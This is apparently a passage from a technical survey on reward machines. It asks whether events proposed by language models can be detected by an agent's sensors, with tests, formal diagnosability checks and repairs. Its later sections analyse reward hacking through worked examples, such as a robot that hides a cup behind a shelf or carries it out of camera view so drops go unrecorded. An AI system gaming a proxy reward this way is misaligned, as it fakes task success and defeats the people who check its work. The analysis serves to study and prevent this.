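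The function `entered_goal_room` tests whether the agent's column number is under 5. The interface doesn't represent rooms, so the model used the leftmost five columns as a substitute, and a comment in the code calls this an "example check". The function works if the goal room is on the left, but on a mirrored map it would return true in the wrong room.

The printed code also breaks several rules on the second critic's checklist. It has a function that the machine never uses (`reached_goal`), a function that depends on another function (`no_key`), and the comment about the columns. These errors are harmless, but they show that including a rule on the checklist doesn't always get an error fixed. A more serious mistake is that the printed machine for a Minecraft-like task assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist in the machine. This is probably a copying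 error in the paper, since the agent learned the whole task.

### What the policy observed

Scanning the whole grid gives a detector an advantage only if the policy can't see the whole grid.

In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the paper's policy receives 39 numbers. They give the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, and the positions and orientations of the objects, now and one step earlier, plus the position of the goal. The policy can work out from these numbers whether the hand is near the object and whether the object is near the goal, which are two of the events. A successful grasp is less certain because the numbers don't include contact forces, but an object that rises with the closed gripper is good evidence of one.

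For the MiniGrid tasks, the paper doesn't specify whether the policy saw the whole grid. By default, a MiniGrid agent sees the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it, but it can be given a view of the whole grid instead. The paper's formal model is fully observable, which would fit the full view, but the paper also calls the policy's input an "observation".

If the policy saw the whole grid, it could see an open door as well as the detector could. If it saw only the cells in front of it, it could no longer see that the door was open after the agent turned away. But the door starts locked, and nothing in DoorKey changes unless the agent changes it, so an agent that remembers opening the door knows that it is open. Similarly, an agent that remembers walking through the last door can know that it is in the goal room. In these tasks, the detectors at most supply information that the agent could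 have worked out from memory.

This depends on the agent being alone. If a second character sometimes closed doors out of the agent's sight, "the door is open" would be hidden from an agent with a limited view. The function `is_door_in_env_open` would still be correct, unchanged, and nothing in ARM-FM's procedure would warn of the problem.

A model that writes events from a full picture of the environment can also leak hidden information, even when every event is readable. In KeyCorridor, the key is in one of several side rooms and the agent has to search for it. The machine's first event is that the agent stands in the purple doorway without a key, which earns 0.1, and the next is that it has the key. The model probably chose the purple door because its picture showed the key behind it. An agent may easily detect that it is in a purple doorway, but the reward and the instruction also reveal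 where to search, which the agent was supposed to find out for itself.

### Which tests could have exposed an undetectable event

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured how well different models write machines, using 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with randomly generated goals and rules. Open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote machines, detectors and instructions, and another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether these were correct. Larger models did much better. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code. The judge hadn't written any of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest performers, so it may have favoured that model.

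A judge of this kind can find code that doesn't match the task, but would have no reason to reject a correct detector for a hidden event. XLand-MiniGrid has 14 kinds of goal, apart from an empty placeholder. Eight involve the agent, such as holding an object or being next to one. The other six depend only on where objects are, such as a pyramid being next to a square. Objects start in random places, so an agent with a limited view may not know whether two are already side by side. A function that compares their coordinates would be right every time, so a judge should mark it as correct. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoided this problem by counting two objects as adjacent only when both are in the agent's view.

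ARM-FM did well in training, which is a more practical test. In three of the harder MiniGrid tasks, agents with its machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while all the other agents, including one with a curiosity bonus, made no progress. In the Minecraft-like world, the agent learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The results are averages over three runs.

However, a hidden event needn't make training fail, because the policy is given the instruction for the current machine state. When a detector signals the event, the instruction changes, and the policy can act on information it couldn't get from its own sensors. In the earlier task with two closed boxes, true labels raised the average reward from 0.9 to 1 this way. Training results can therefore be good even when the policy can't sense an event, and such events could even improve them. The agent would fail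 later, when it has to work without the simulator.

The paper's table of human interventions includes a missing transition for a dropped key, which a person can spot by reading the machine. To spot an undetectable event, the person would also have to know what the policy observes, and neither the machine nor the detector code contains that information. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that formal verification might one day replace the human check, but a verifier would need a model of the agent's sensors to spot undetectable events.

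### Detectors that receive only images

An undetectable event is harder to overlook if the detector cannot access the simulator's state. In RM-VLM, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, a language model chooses the events, as in ARM-FM, but a vision-language model then labels them from images. The language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment at once, with a description of the environment's physical constraints. It writes one list of propositions for all the tasks, then a machine for each task.

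They tested this with Gemma-4-31B, a model that handles both text and images, on 12 tasks with ten runs each. In every run, its propositions included all those an expert had listed as necessary. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert's and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct, so choosing the events from scratch made little difference to the machines. These tests didn't involve the camera. The policies in the later experiments were trained with the expert's propositions and machines, not the model's.

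One environment has a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. On three of its four tasks, the agent did as well with a vision model's labels of the images as with true labels. On the fourth, closing and locking both the drawer and the window, it succeeded 53% of the time with the vision model's labels and 97% with true labels. This is the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and a closed window, which the vision model labelled least reliably.

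Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the vision model's labels with true labels on a sample of runs to measure how often the model reports each proposition when it is true and how often when it is false. These rates are the closest thing in this literature to a measurement of which proposed events are detectable, but they don't show whether an error comes from missing information or poor vision. If the model labels a drawer closed when it is open by a few millimetres, the gap may be hidden from the camera, in which case no model could label it reliably, or the image may show the gap and the model may have missed it.

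Another of their experiments tests a task in which progress depends on a past event. A vision model rated an agent's progress on the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", using frames in shuffled order. The correlation between its ratings and the true order of the frames was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. When the environment painted visited objects yellow, the correlation rose to 0.88. Like the crack in the dropped cup, the yellow paint makes a past event visible in the present image. Splitting each run at the moment the agent reached the triangle, and rating the two parts separately, raised the correlation to 0.99.

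Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared ARM-FM with a method that doesn't address this difficulty. It rewarded the agent directly with scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well an image matches a sentence. For one task, the sentence described an agent that had reached the goal room after collecting two keys and opening two doors, but an image of the final position might not show that the agent ever held the first key. The agent made no progress with this reward, which the researchers attribute to CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and MiniGrid's abstract graphics. These were probably a large part of the problem, because CLIP also failed on DoorKey, where the sentence describes only an open door and the agent's location.

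### Choosing from a fixed list

Other systems give the language model a set of events in advance instead of letting it invent them. Parac, Ardon and colleagues mention several that use predefined propositions to translate English into temporal logic or reward machines, including work by Alsadat and colleagues from 2025.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model to choose an agent's actions and another to review past runs and write rules against wasteful or invalid actions. For example, one rule forbids an agent with a wooden pickaxe from crafting another at the next step. The reviewing model can use only propositions from a list. For Minecraft, the researchers wrote the list by hand. For a set of 100 household tasks, a program built the list from the propositions needed for the goals and safety rules, then added others for changes it detected in exploratory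 runs. With the reviewing model's rules, the agent completed 25% more household tasks than the same planner did without them.

LogicGuard formally defines every proposition as a function of the description that the acting model receives, so it can always be read from that description, whatever rules the reviewing model writes. This guarantee depends on the description, which is text that a robot with a camera might not be able to produce.

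A list doesn't guarantee detectability if its designer assumed that everything on it could be observed. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025) let farm workers give spoken instructions to grape-harvesting robots. The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 picks out the phrases that refer to places, conditions or actions, such as "line 1" and "call the support robot".
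2. A specially trained model replaces these phrases with letters and translates the sentence into a temporal-logic formula.
3. The system replaces each letter with the closest entry in a fixed list, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.

The list comes from the robot's planning software, which assumes that the robot can check the state of the world after each action. The designers did allow for this check to fail when the robot judges the ripeness of grapes, so a bunch can be ripe, unripe or unknown.

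The third step can match an instruction to the wrong event on the list, a risk that open vocabularies don't have. Suppose a worker says "never drop a bunch of grapes" and the list has no entry for dropping. The closest entry might be harvesting a bunch. Unless something rejects poor matches, the system will produce a valid formula about harvesting, and the robot will correctly monitor harvesting instead of dropping.

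A fixed list also limits which tasks a person can specify. Sakçak and colleagues give the example of a robot that must work out its location from landmarks. The designer may want it to become sure of its location and stay sure, or only to become sure again from time to time. Both tasks need a proposition for "the robot knows where it is". The vineyard system has propositions for where each robot is, but none for what a robot knows about its location.

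Detectable events are easier to list for software agents, because these agents act by calling tools that keep records. *MENTOR* (2026) checks such agents against the rules in a manual. Each proposition in its specifications belongs to one tool and has a condition on the recorded call and its outcome. For example, "the refund was paid" might mean that the payment tool returned a success message. A program with access to the records can always check for that message, but the money may still not have arrived.

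### How often models propose undetectable events

No study seems to have measured how often language models propose events that the agent cannot detect. ARM-FM's prompts contain no instruction to consider whether the agent can detect an event, and its code gives the detectors access to the full state. This evidence doesn't show whether models would avoid undetectable events if the prompt described the agent's sensors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the machines for ARM-FM's grid worlds, and current models may be more likely to raise the issue without being instructed to.

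In ARM-FM's MiniGrid tasks, the agent's own history is probably enough to detect almost any event, whichever language model wrote it, because only the agent can open doors and move objects. Counting the exceptions would be more informative in tasks where people or other robots also change things, since a model could easily propose an event that happens while the agent is in another room.

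## How to test whether an event can be detected

A designer can check which of a language model's proposed events the agent is able to detect. Four tests are useful, and the later ones need more data or a better understanding of the environment:

| Test | What it requires | What a pass proves | What a fail proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the detector's code with the agent's observation | The code and a list of what the agent observes | The agent can detect whatever the code computes | This code can't run on the agent's sensors |
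| Search for equal observations or histories with different labels | Recorded episodes with true labels | Only that such conflicts are rare in episodes like these | The proposition isn't readable, or it is hidden |
| Train a classifier on histories | Many labelled episodes | Histories like the recorded ones contain enough evidence | Nothing certain, since the classifier may be at fault |
| Run two copies of a model of the environment | A model that includes every possible event | In the model, the agent always finds out within a fixed number of steps | In the model, the agent may never find out |

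### Comparing the code with the sensors

The easiest test is to list every variable that the detector's code reads, including inside any functions it calls, and check whether each one is in the agent's observation. A programmer can automate this by passing the detector an object that contains only the observation. If the detector tries to read anything else, it stops with an error.

A language model might write a detector for *in-box* that compares the coordinates of the cup and the box. This code fails because the cup robot has a camera image and a gripper reading but no coordinates. The event may still be detectable, because the image can show the cup in the box while the lid is open. Someone has to write a different detector or move on to the next test.

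If the code reads only the current observation, whatever it computes can be read from that observation. However, the event's name may mean more than the code checks. A detector for *holding the cup* that checks only whether the fingers stopped before they met will pass this test, but it will also report that the cup is held when the fingers are holding a can.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a similar check for software agents, which compares an agent's instructions with its tools before it runs. In one example, an agent is instructed to issue refunds, but none of its tools shows whether the customer's returned item has arrived. This gap is visible only when the instructions and tools are examined together. ARM-FM's critic could make the same comparison if its prompt included a list of the agent's sensors.

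Another option is to write the conditions directly over observations. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace the labelling function with formulas on the reward machine's transitions. A transition might require $2 \le x < 3$, where $x$ is a number the environment outputs at every step. In one of their tasks, a car must drive up the right-hand hill, return to the valley with almost no speed, and then drive up the left-hand hill. The formulas can include speed because the environment outputs it.

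With the same random seeds, agents with these machines performed exactly like agents with ordinary reward machines, as expected, since the formulas do what the labelling function did. Krug and Neider use "state" and "observation" for the same thing, so nothing in their environments is hidden. On a robot with a camera, their conditions would always pass the first test, but no formula over one image of a closed lid could express that the cup is inside.

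Their method for learning the machine searches for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in a set of runs, adding a state whenever no machine of the current size fits. If two runs had the same observations but different rewards, no machine of any size could fit both, and the search would add states forever.

### Searching recorded episodes

The second test looks for such conflicts directly by comparing steps from many recorded episodes. The record needs the observation, action and true label at each step. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person who opens the box. If two steps have the same observation but different labels, the proposition isn't readable. If they also have the same history, the proposition is hidden. Both conclusions depend on the labels being correct.

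Suppose 2,000 runs of the cup task end with the same image, a closed box at the left end of the table. The robot's histories fall into four groups:

| What happened earlier, as far as the robot could observe | Cup in the box | Cup not in the box | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It closed the box without putting the cup in | 0 | 400 | not in | 0 |
| It put the cup in and stayed beside the box | 600 | 0 | in | 0 |
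| It put the cup in, left the room, and found the box where it had been | 855 | 20 | in | 20 |
| It put the cup in, left the room, and found that the box had moved | 45 | 80 | not in | 45 |
| All runs | 1,500 | 500 | | 65 |

The final image is the same in all 2,000 runs, but the cup is not in the box in 500 of them, so *in-box* can't be read from that image. The last two groups each contain both labels, so it is also hidden.

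The table also gives the lowest error that any detector could reach on these runs. A detector has to give the same answer throughout a group, so it does best by choosing the more common label. If group $g$ has $n_g^+$ cases where the proposition is true and $n_g^-$ where it is false, and there are $N$ cases in all, the lowest error is

$$e_{\min} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_g \min(n_g^+, n_g^-).$$

With only the final image, all the runs form one group, and the best detector is wrong in 500 of 2,000 cases, or 25%. With the whole history, it is wrong in 65 cases, or 3.25%. More training can't reduce these errors on these runs, because the missing information isn't in the input.

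A conflict between sampled runs proves that an event can't be detected, but finding no conflict doesn't prove that it can. If a visitor takes the cup in one out of a thousand runs with the same history, a sample of 100 such runs has about a 90% chance of containing no theft. After $n$ independent runs with the same history and the same label, one can be 95% confident only that the other label occurs in less than about $3/n$ of such runs.

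Camera images make this worse because two images are almost never identical. Each image forms its own group, so there are no conflicts and the formula gives a lowest error of zero, even for a proposition that cannot be read from the image. Rounding the images so that they match can create false conflicts, because the lost detail might have distinguished the two cases.

A designer with a simulator can create the conflicting pair by loading a saved state with the cup in the closed box, deleting the cup, and rendering the image again. If the two images are identical and the robot can reach both states, *in-box* isn't readable. To show that *in-box* is hidden, the designer also needs a way for the cup to disappear without changing anything the robot observed earlier.

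### Training a classifier

When histories don't repeat, you can train a classifier to predict the label from patterns that the histories share, using some of the recorded episodes for training and the others for testing. Each episode should go entirely into one set or the other, because neighbouring steps of an episode are so similar that the classifier could otherwise score well by memorising them.

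Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If the robot drops the cup in one run out of a thousand, a detector that never reports a drop is right in 99.9% of runs. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that it reports.

If the event is "the cup is missing", the best detector reports it in the first and last groups of the 2,000 runs. That gives 525 reports, of which 480 are correct, so its precision is 91%. The cup is missing in 500 runs, so its recall is 96%. But most of the correct reports come from runs in which the robot never put the cup in. Among the 1,000 runs in which the robot left the room, precision is only 64% and recall is 80%. The figures are worth reporting separately for the cases where the event might be hidden.

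A high score on new episodes is good evidence that the history contains the information a detector needs. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the classifier failed to learn it. One way to tell which is to train the same classifier again with the cup's true position as an extra input. If it now succeeds, the training method works and the original input probably lacked the information. If it still fails, the problem is the classifier or the data.

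The recorded actions can also reveal the label. Suppose the policy that generated the episodes received true labels from the simulator and sent the robot to the cupboard for another cup whenever the first one was missing. A classifier that sees past actions can learn that walking to the cupboard means the cup is missing. It will then score almost perfectly on an event that the robot's sensors can't detect. The second test would miss conflicts for the same reason. The episodes should come from a policy that has no access to the labels.

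Even a clean result applies only to behaviour like that in the recordings. A robot that moves at random may never carry the cup behind the box, but after training it may do so in every run because the route is shorter. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the car that learned to reverse through the intersection had the same effect on detection. A designer can record new episodes with the trained policy and repeat both tests, but further training may change the behaviour again.

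### Running two copies of the environment

The fourth test covers behaviour that nobody has recorded, but it needs a model of the environment. It comes from research on fault diagnosis in machines. A discrete-event system is an automaton whose transitions are events, some observable and some not. The fault is one of the unobservable events. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, introduced the standard definition of when an observer can always find out about a fault. With a drop as the fault, the system is diagnosable if

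$$\forall s\;\exists n\;\forall t:\; |t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every run that looks like } st \text{ contains a drop.}$$

Here $s$ is any run that ends with a drop, $t$ is any continuation of $s$, and $|t|$ is the number of events in $t$. In words, if the robot drops the cup and enough events follow, the observations rule out every run without a drop.

*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes two ways to check whether an event can be detected. One tracks the set of states that fit the observations so far, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. The other runs two copies of the system that share every observable event but can have unobservable events separately, so both copies always produce the same observations. The system fails the test if the copies can enter a loop in which the event, such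 as a drop, has happened in one copy but not in the other. For a model with 1,000 states, this method searches at most a million pairs of states.

Suppose the robot keeps setting the cup down behind the box, out of view, and picking it up again. Sometimes it opens its fingers too early and the cup falls the last ten centimetres. After each pickup, the robot holds the cup in front of the camera. The observable events are the fingers opening, the fingers closing and what the camera shows. If a fall leaves no mark, the two copies can run like this:

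| Step | Observation in both copies | Copy without a drop | Copy with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | in the gripper | in the gripper |
| 1 | fingers open | on the table | falls, now on the table and dropped |
| 2 | fingers close | in the gripper | in the gripper, dropped |
| 3 | smooth cup | in the gripper | in the gripper, dropped |
| 4 | fingers open | on the table | on the table, dropped |

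At step 4, both copies are in the same states as at the end of step 1, so they can repeat steps 2 to 4 for ever. The drop isn't diagnosable, and waiting longer won't help.

Now suppose that every fall cracks the cup and nothing else does. At step 3, the camera shows a crack in one copy and a smooth cup in the other. The copies have no observation in common, so the pair can't continue and there is no loop. The drop is therefore diagnosable, and the robot detects it two observations after it happens. There is always a limit on the delay for an event that passes the test, because copies that never enter a loop can go through each mixed pair of states at most once.

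The loop returns if only some falls crack the cup. It also returns if every fall cracks the cup but there is no limit on how long the crack takes to show, even though the robot would then nearly always find out. If the crack has a 20% chance of appearing at each look, only about 1% of falls would still be undetected after 20 looks. The test ignores probabilities, so it fails any system in which an event could stay unnoticed forever.

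Diagnosability treats the fault as permanent, so it suits "was dropped" but not *in-box*, which can become false again. For *in-box*, the designer can look for a reachable pair in which the cup is in the box in one copy but not in the other. If there is no such pair, Yin calls the system distinguishable, and the history determines at every step, without delay, whether the cup is in the box.

For the loop test, Yin assumes that the system never stops and never runs forever without producing an observation. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) notes that the standard methods usually don't work without these assumptions. In *A remark on diagnosability verification*, Zhang (2026) points out that a test published in 2011 was said to need no such assumptions, and gives a system on which it fails.

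Training episodes end, so if the cup falls at the last step, the copies can't enter a loop afterwards. The drop then passes the test even though the robot can't detect it. A designer can fix this by adding an observable "episode over" event that repeats forever once an episode ends. Two copies that end with the same observations, one with a drop and one without, then form a loop. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives a fast test that needs neither assumption.

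The result also depends on the model. If the designer wrongly believed that every fall cracks the cup, the test would report that a fall can be detected. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1998) describes the approach as suitable for failures that cause a distinct change in the system's status. Someone has to know what those changes are. The program's rules can supply the model for a grid world, but a person would have to write a simplified model for a robot in a kitchen, and the proof would apply only to that model.

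### A simulator predicate is not a sensor

Some recent systems filter the events that a language model proposes, though they may test something other than whether the agent can observe them. *STRUCTRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Claude Opus 4.8 divides each kitchen task into subtasks, and the robot earns a reward for each subtask it completes in a valid order.

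The model's prompt requires every subtask to be physically checkable and to represent real progress. "Approach the box" fails the first requirement because it is hard to define exactly when the robot has done it. "Open the gripper" fails the second because it can also happen during a failed attempt. The model receives a text description of the task but no description of the cameras, so it cannot judge what they can show.

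A fixed set of rules then turns each subtask into a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state, called a predicate. For example, "place the chicken in the bowl" becomes a check that the bowl contains the chicken. The predicate for grasping an object is a latch, so it stays true if the object slips out later. StructRL discards a subtask in any of these cases:

- No rule covers its wording.
- It is already true at the start, or it doesn't reliably indicate progress.
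- The demonstrations don't show how long it should take. To check this, the researchers replay 100 demonstrations of each task and remove predicates that rarely become true or that the replay doesn't reproduce.
- It duplicates another subtask.

These criteria remove events that the simulator can't check or that would make poor rewards, but none of them tests whether the predicate can be read from the robot's observation. For example, one task is to rinse the left, centre and right of a sink, and the simulator records which parts the robot has rinsed. The policy chooses the robot's movements from the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Unless a rinsed part looks different from an unrinsed one, the policy can't determine which parts are done.

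The rewards still raised one policy's success rate on 16 kitchen tasks from 38.6% to 49.1%, while the best competing method reached 41.5%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that training on a real robot would require signals from its sensors.

One of their experiments replaced the predicates with Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from eight images of the run so far. Success on ten tabletop tasks fell from 96.6% to 94.2% for one policy and from 96.2% to 93.0% for another. The loss is small, but these tasks were in Robometer's training data. Robometer also estimates overall progress rather than detecting particular events, so the gap doesn't measure detection errors alone.

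### Leaving a fact unknown

A detector could also decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planning agent for simulated household tasks that works this way. A component called the grounder turns observations into facts, and it may output a fact only if there is direct evidence for it. If the agent hasn't looked inside the microwave, "the apple is in the microwave" is unknown rather than true or false.

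The agent keeps these facts separate from its guesses. When a plan depends on an unknown fact, a language model estimates how likely the fact is to be true and how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is close to 50% or too uncertain, the agent looks, for example by opening the microwave. Otherwise it uses the guess to rule out plans. Before the agent acts on a plan, a verifier checks that every condition of the plan is an established fact or follows from established facts.

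Errors in the guesses therefore can't make a bad plan pass. If the initial facts are right and the verifier is sound, the probability that an accepted plan can work is at least

$$1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p),$$

where $Q$ contains the facts established after the start and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the largest probability that fact $p$ is wrong. With five such facts and an error of at most 1% each, this is at least 95%. The 1% has to include the possibility that a fact has changed since the agent checked it. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that checks a person's calendar and schedules a meeting much later, when it ought to check again.

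The algorithm as printed has a gap. Once the agent has guessed a fact, it no longer counts it as unresolved and never goes to check. The verifier will then reject any plan that needs that fact, unless that fact follows from other facts. This is safe, but the agent may give up on a plan that a single observation would have confirmed.

Qu reports an average success rate of 98.7% on 134 household tasks, against 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference of about half a task. Removing the verifier is more informative, because it raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and made the agent replan twice as often.

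A reward machine can't use "unknown" directly, because it treats every proposition that isn't in its input as false. The robot therefore gets no reward for *in-box* until somebody confirms that the cup is there, while a *drop* that nobody saw counts as no drop, an error in the robot's favor. A designer who wants the machine to respond to missing evidence needs separate propositions for what the robot knows, like those in *Seeing is Believing*.

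### Repairs

**Adding a sensor** works if it separates the cases that look alike. In the 2,000 runs, the scale described earlier would reduce the lowest error from 3.25% to zero. The test with two copies helps in choosing a sensor because it lists every loop in which the copies look the same, and the new sensor must give different readings for the two copies somewhere in each loop. Yin describes the general problem of choosing which events to make observable, and *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* notes that fast algorithms can also modify a system to make it diagnosable.

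**Adding a looking action** creates less extra work if the robot looks selectively. If it lifts the lid only when the box has moved, it looks in 125 of the 2,000 runs, and the errors fall from 65 to 20. To remove all the errors, it has to look in all 1,000 runs in which it left the room. Looking can also disturb things, as Qu notes about opening containers. A later look can't reveal a fall that left no mark, so to detect one, the robot would have to keep the cup in front of the camera the whole time.

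**Restating the event** means replacing it with a similar event that the robot can detect. In all 2,000 runs, the history shows whether "the robot put the cup in the box and closed the lid" is true. It was true in 1,600 runs, but the cup was still in the box in only 1,500, so treating the new event as proof that the cup is there would be wrong in 5% of all runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task, and the error rate may change once the robot trains on the new event.

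**Removing a doubtful event** does little harm if the event only marked progress. When Yin and colleagues varied the number of rewarded subtasks, the robot succeeded 50.4% of the time with an average of five per task, 49.1% with about two and a half, 45.9% with one, and 40.2% with none. With 52 per task, the success rate fell to 37.6%. But "never dropped" is part of what counts as success, and without it a robot that drops the cup and picks it up again earns the full reward.

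## How agents exploit observable proxies for hidden events

If a designer rewards an observable proxy instead of a hidden event, the agent may learn to produce the proxy without the event. This behaviour can look like that of an agent with a false belief, but the causes are different, and fixing a false belief may not make the proxy any harder to exploit.

### Mistakes that earn nothing

Three of the agents that Li and colleagues trained behaved in ways that look like cheating. The car reversed through red lights, the miner dug repeatedly in one cell, and the cleaning agent stayed outside the kitchen until it was almost certain that the chores were done. The car couldn't see the light, which was red less than half the time, so its best guess was always that it had not driven through a red light.

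However, the reward in training came from the true labels, so the agents gained nothing from being wrong. The picture changes if the reward comes from the agent's own estimate of the machine state:

| Behaviour | Under the true reward | If the reward came from the agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse through the intersection on red | A penalty on reaching home | No penalty, because the estimate never records the violation |
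| Dig nine times in the 0.3 cell, then go to the depot | 0, because the cell contains pyrite | About 0.96 |
| Wait ten steps outside the kitchen, then leave the house | 0.04 on average | About 0.95 |

In the kitchen task, the door and the chores subtract 0.15 on average, so an agent that cleans receives 0.85 under either reward. Waiting does badly under the true reward but beats cleaning under the estimated one. Parac and colleagues use an estimated reward when they reward the agent for becoming more confident of success.

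Training on the true reward should discourage such mistakes, but the agents' estimates of the machine state interfered. The miner computed an action's value by weighting its value in each machine state by the miner's belief in that state. Every delivery of real gold therefore raised the value of believing that it had gold, regardless of what it had actually dug up. The miner could also dig again without a penalty, since only moves carried one. The car's penalty came long after the intersection, and nothing in its estimated machine state connected the two.

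Better beliefs fix belief errors, and the agents with a history model made none of these errors. But an agent with accurate beliefs can still exploit a proxy, because it can earn the reward even when it knows the event hasn't happened. The two faults also look different in the training records, because a belief error lowers the training reward, while exploiting a proxy raises it without raising true success.

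### The cup behind the shelf

Suppose the robot should put the cup in the box and close the lid, and the designer rewards "cup not visible and lid closed". In the recorded runs, the cup always ends up either on the table or in the box, so the proxy is right every time. But there is also a shelf, and the camera can't see behind it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot's options are:

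| What the robot does | Steps | Value under the proxy | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the cup behind the shelf and closes the empty box | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Puts the cup in the box and closes it | 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

An agent that maximises the proxy reward hides the cup. In general, an optimal agent exploits a proxy if some policy that doesn't bring about the event earns more proxy reward than every policy that does. For a single reward of 1 at the end, the condition is

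$$\hat p_{\text{fake}}\,\gamma^{n_{\text{fake}}} - c_{\text{fake}} \;>\; \hat p_{\text{real}}\,\gamma^{n_{\text{real}}} - c_{\text{real}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the behaviour triggers the proxy, $n$ is the number of steps it takes, and $c$ is any other cost. "Fake" and "real" refer to the best policies of each kind.

This formula doesn't include the proxy's accuracy on recorded runs. If those recordings contain no hidden cups, high accuracy on them is little evidence that the proxy will prevent exploitation. If the proxy detects at least 14% of hidden cups and gives no reward for them, putting the cup in the box is a better choice than hiding it. But if the robot succeeds in boxing the cup only 70% of the time, the proxy has to detect 40%. The proxy is therefore easier to exploit on difficult tasks, because the honest policy earns less.

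### Which detection errors help the agent

For a condition of the form "never $X$", the agent loses reward when the detector reports $X$. For "eventually $X$", it gains reward. The same detection error therefore has opposite effects:

| | The detector misses a real $X$ | The detector reports an $X$ that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Never $X$" | The agent keeps a reward it should lose | The agent loses a reward it has earned |
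| "Eventually $X$" | The agent misses a reward it has earned | The agent gets a reward it hasn't earned |

Suppose the robot can carry the cup either in front of the camera or behind the box. In front of the camera, it drops the cup in 2% of runs, and the camera records every drop. Behind the box, it drops the cup in 10% of runs, and the camera records none. Ignoring discounting, a reward of 1 for "no drop detected" averages 0.98 on the visible route and 1 on the hidden one, although the true values are 0.98 and 0.90. The robot will learn to go behind the box, where it drops the cup five times as often. It can learn this without any notion of deception, because runs behind the box never lose reward.

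When a task requires an event to happen "eventually", a missed detection gives the robot an incentive to make the event easier to see. If the camera recognises the cup only from the front, the robot can learn to turn the cup round. False reports that the event has happened are still a danger.

The wording of the task doesn't always show which row applies. "The cup is in the closed box at some point" is an "eventually" condition, but its proxy includes "cup not visible", so failing to see the cup earns the reward. To find the dangerous errors, a designer has to check whether each detector's report raises or lowers the reward.

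### Do rewards that cancel prevent exploitation?

An agent can also exploit a reward by earning it repeatedly. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their reward machines prevent this. Their Proposition 1 states that an optimal policy for the machine's reward is also optimal for the original task if no cycle of machine states has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. The yellow key meets the first condition because the agent gets 0.1 for picking it up and −0.1 for losing it, so the two rewards cancel.

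These sums leave out discounting, but the paper's agents in these tasks used a discount factor of 0.99. Picking up the key and losing it $k$ steps later is then worth

$$0.1\,(1 - 0.99^k),$$

which is 0.001 if the agent drops it at the next step and 0.063 if it waits 100 steps. So the cycle does have a positive value. This does little harm here, since picking up and dropping the key for ever is worth only about 0.05, half as much as picking it up once and keeping it.

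The proof sketch describes the intermediate rewards as potential-based shaping, in which the added rewards do cancel exactly under discounting. Each machine state has a potential $\Phi(u)$, and a step from $u$ to $u'$ adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the potential is 0.1 with the key and 0 without it, the added reward is 0.099 for picking up the key, −0.001 for each further step with it, and −0.1 for losing it. ARM-FM's machines leave out the −0.001 per step.

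A bigger problem is that one of the printed machines breaks the rule, although the paper says that they all satisfy it. The Meta-World machine, for the robot arm, has this loop:

| Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hand comes near the object | $u_0$ to $u_1$ | +0.2 |
| The hand grasps the object | $u_1$ to $u_2$ | +0.4 |
| The hand lets go | $u_2$ to $u_0$ | −0.4 |

Each round earns 0.2, and the hand is still near the object, so the next round can begin immediately. Without discounting, fifteen rounds earn 3.0 from the machine, while completing the task directly earns 2.9. Sending the machine back to $u_1$ when the hand lets go would fix this. Creus Castanver and colleagues report a different fault in this environment. The agent initially grasped the object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled the initial rewards.

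Now suppose the agent drops the key and nothing detects it. The machine stays in $u_1$ and the agent keeps its 0.1, but it can't earn it again, because picking up the key in $u_1$ gives no reward. A detector error can change which path the machine takes, but not how much reward each path gives. So if no cycle has a positive total reward, detector errors can't create one.

Proposition 1 protects against collecting a reward many times, but the agent can still collect it once for something that didn't happen if the machine state is wrong. This matters little for the key, because the door won't open without it. There is no such physical check on whether the cup was ever dropped, so if it falls unseen, the robot can still put it in the box and collect the entire final reward.

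### Evaluators with a limited view

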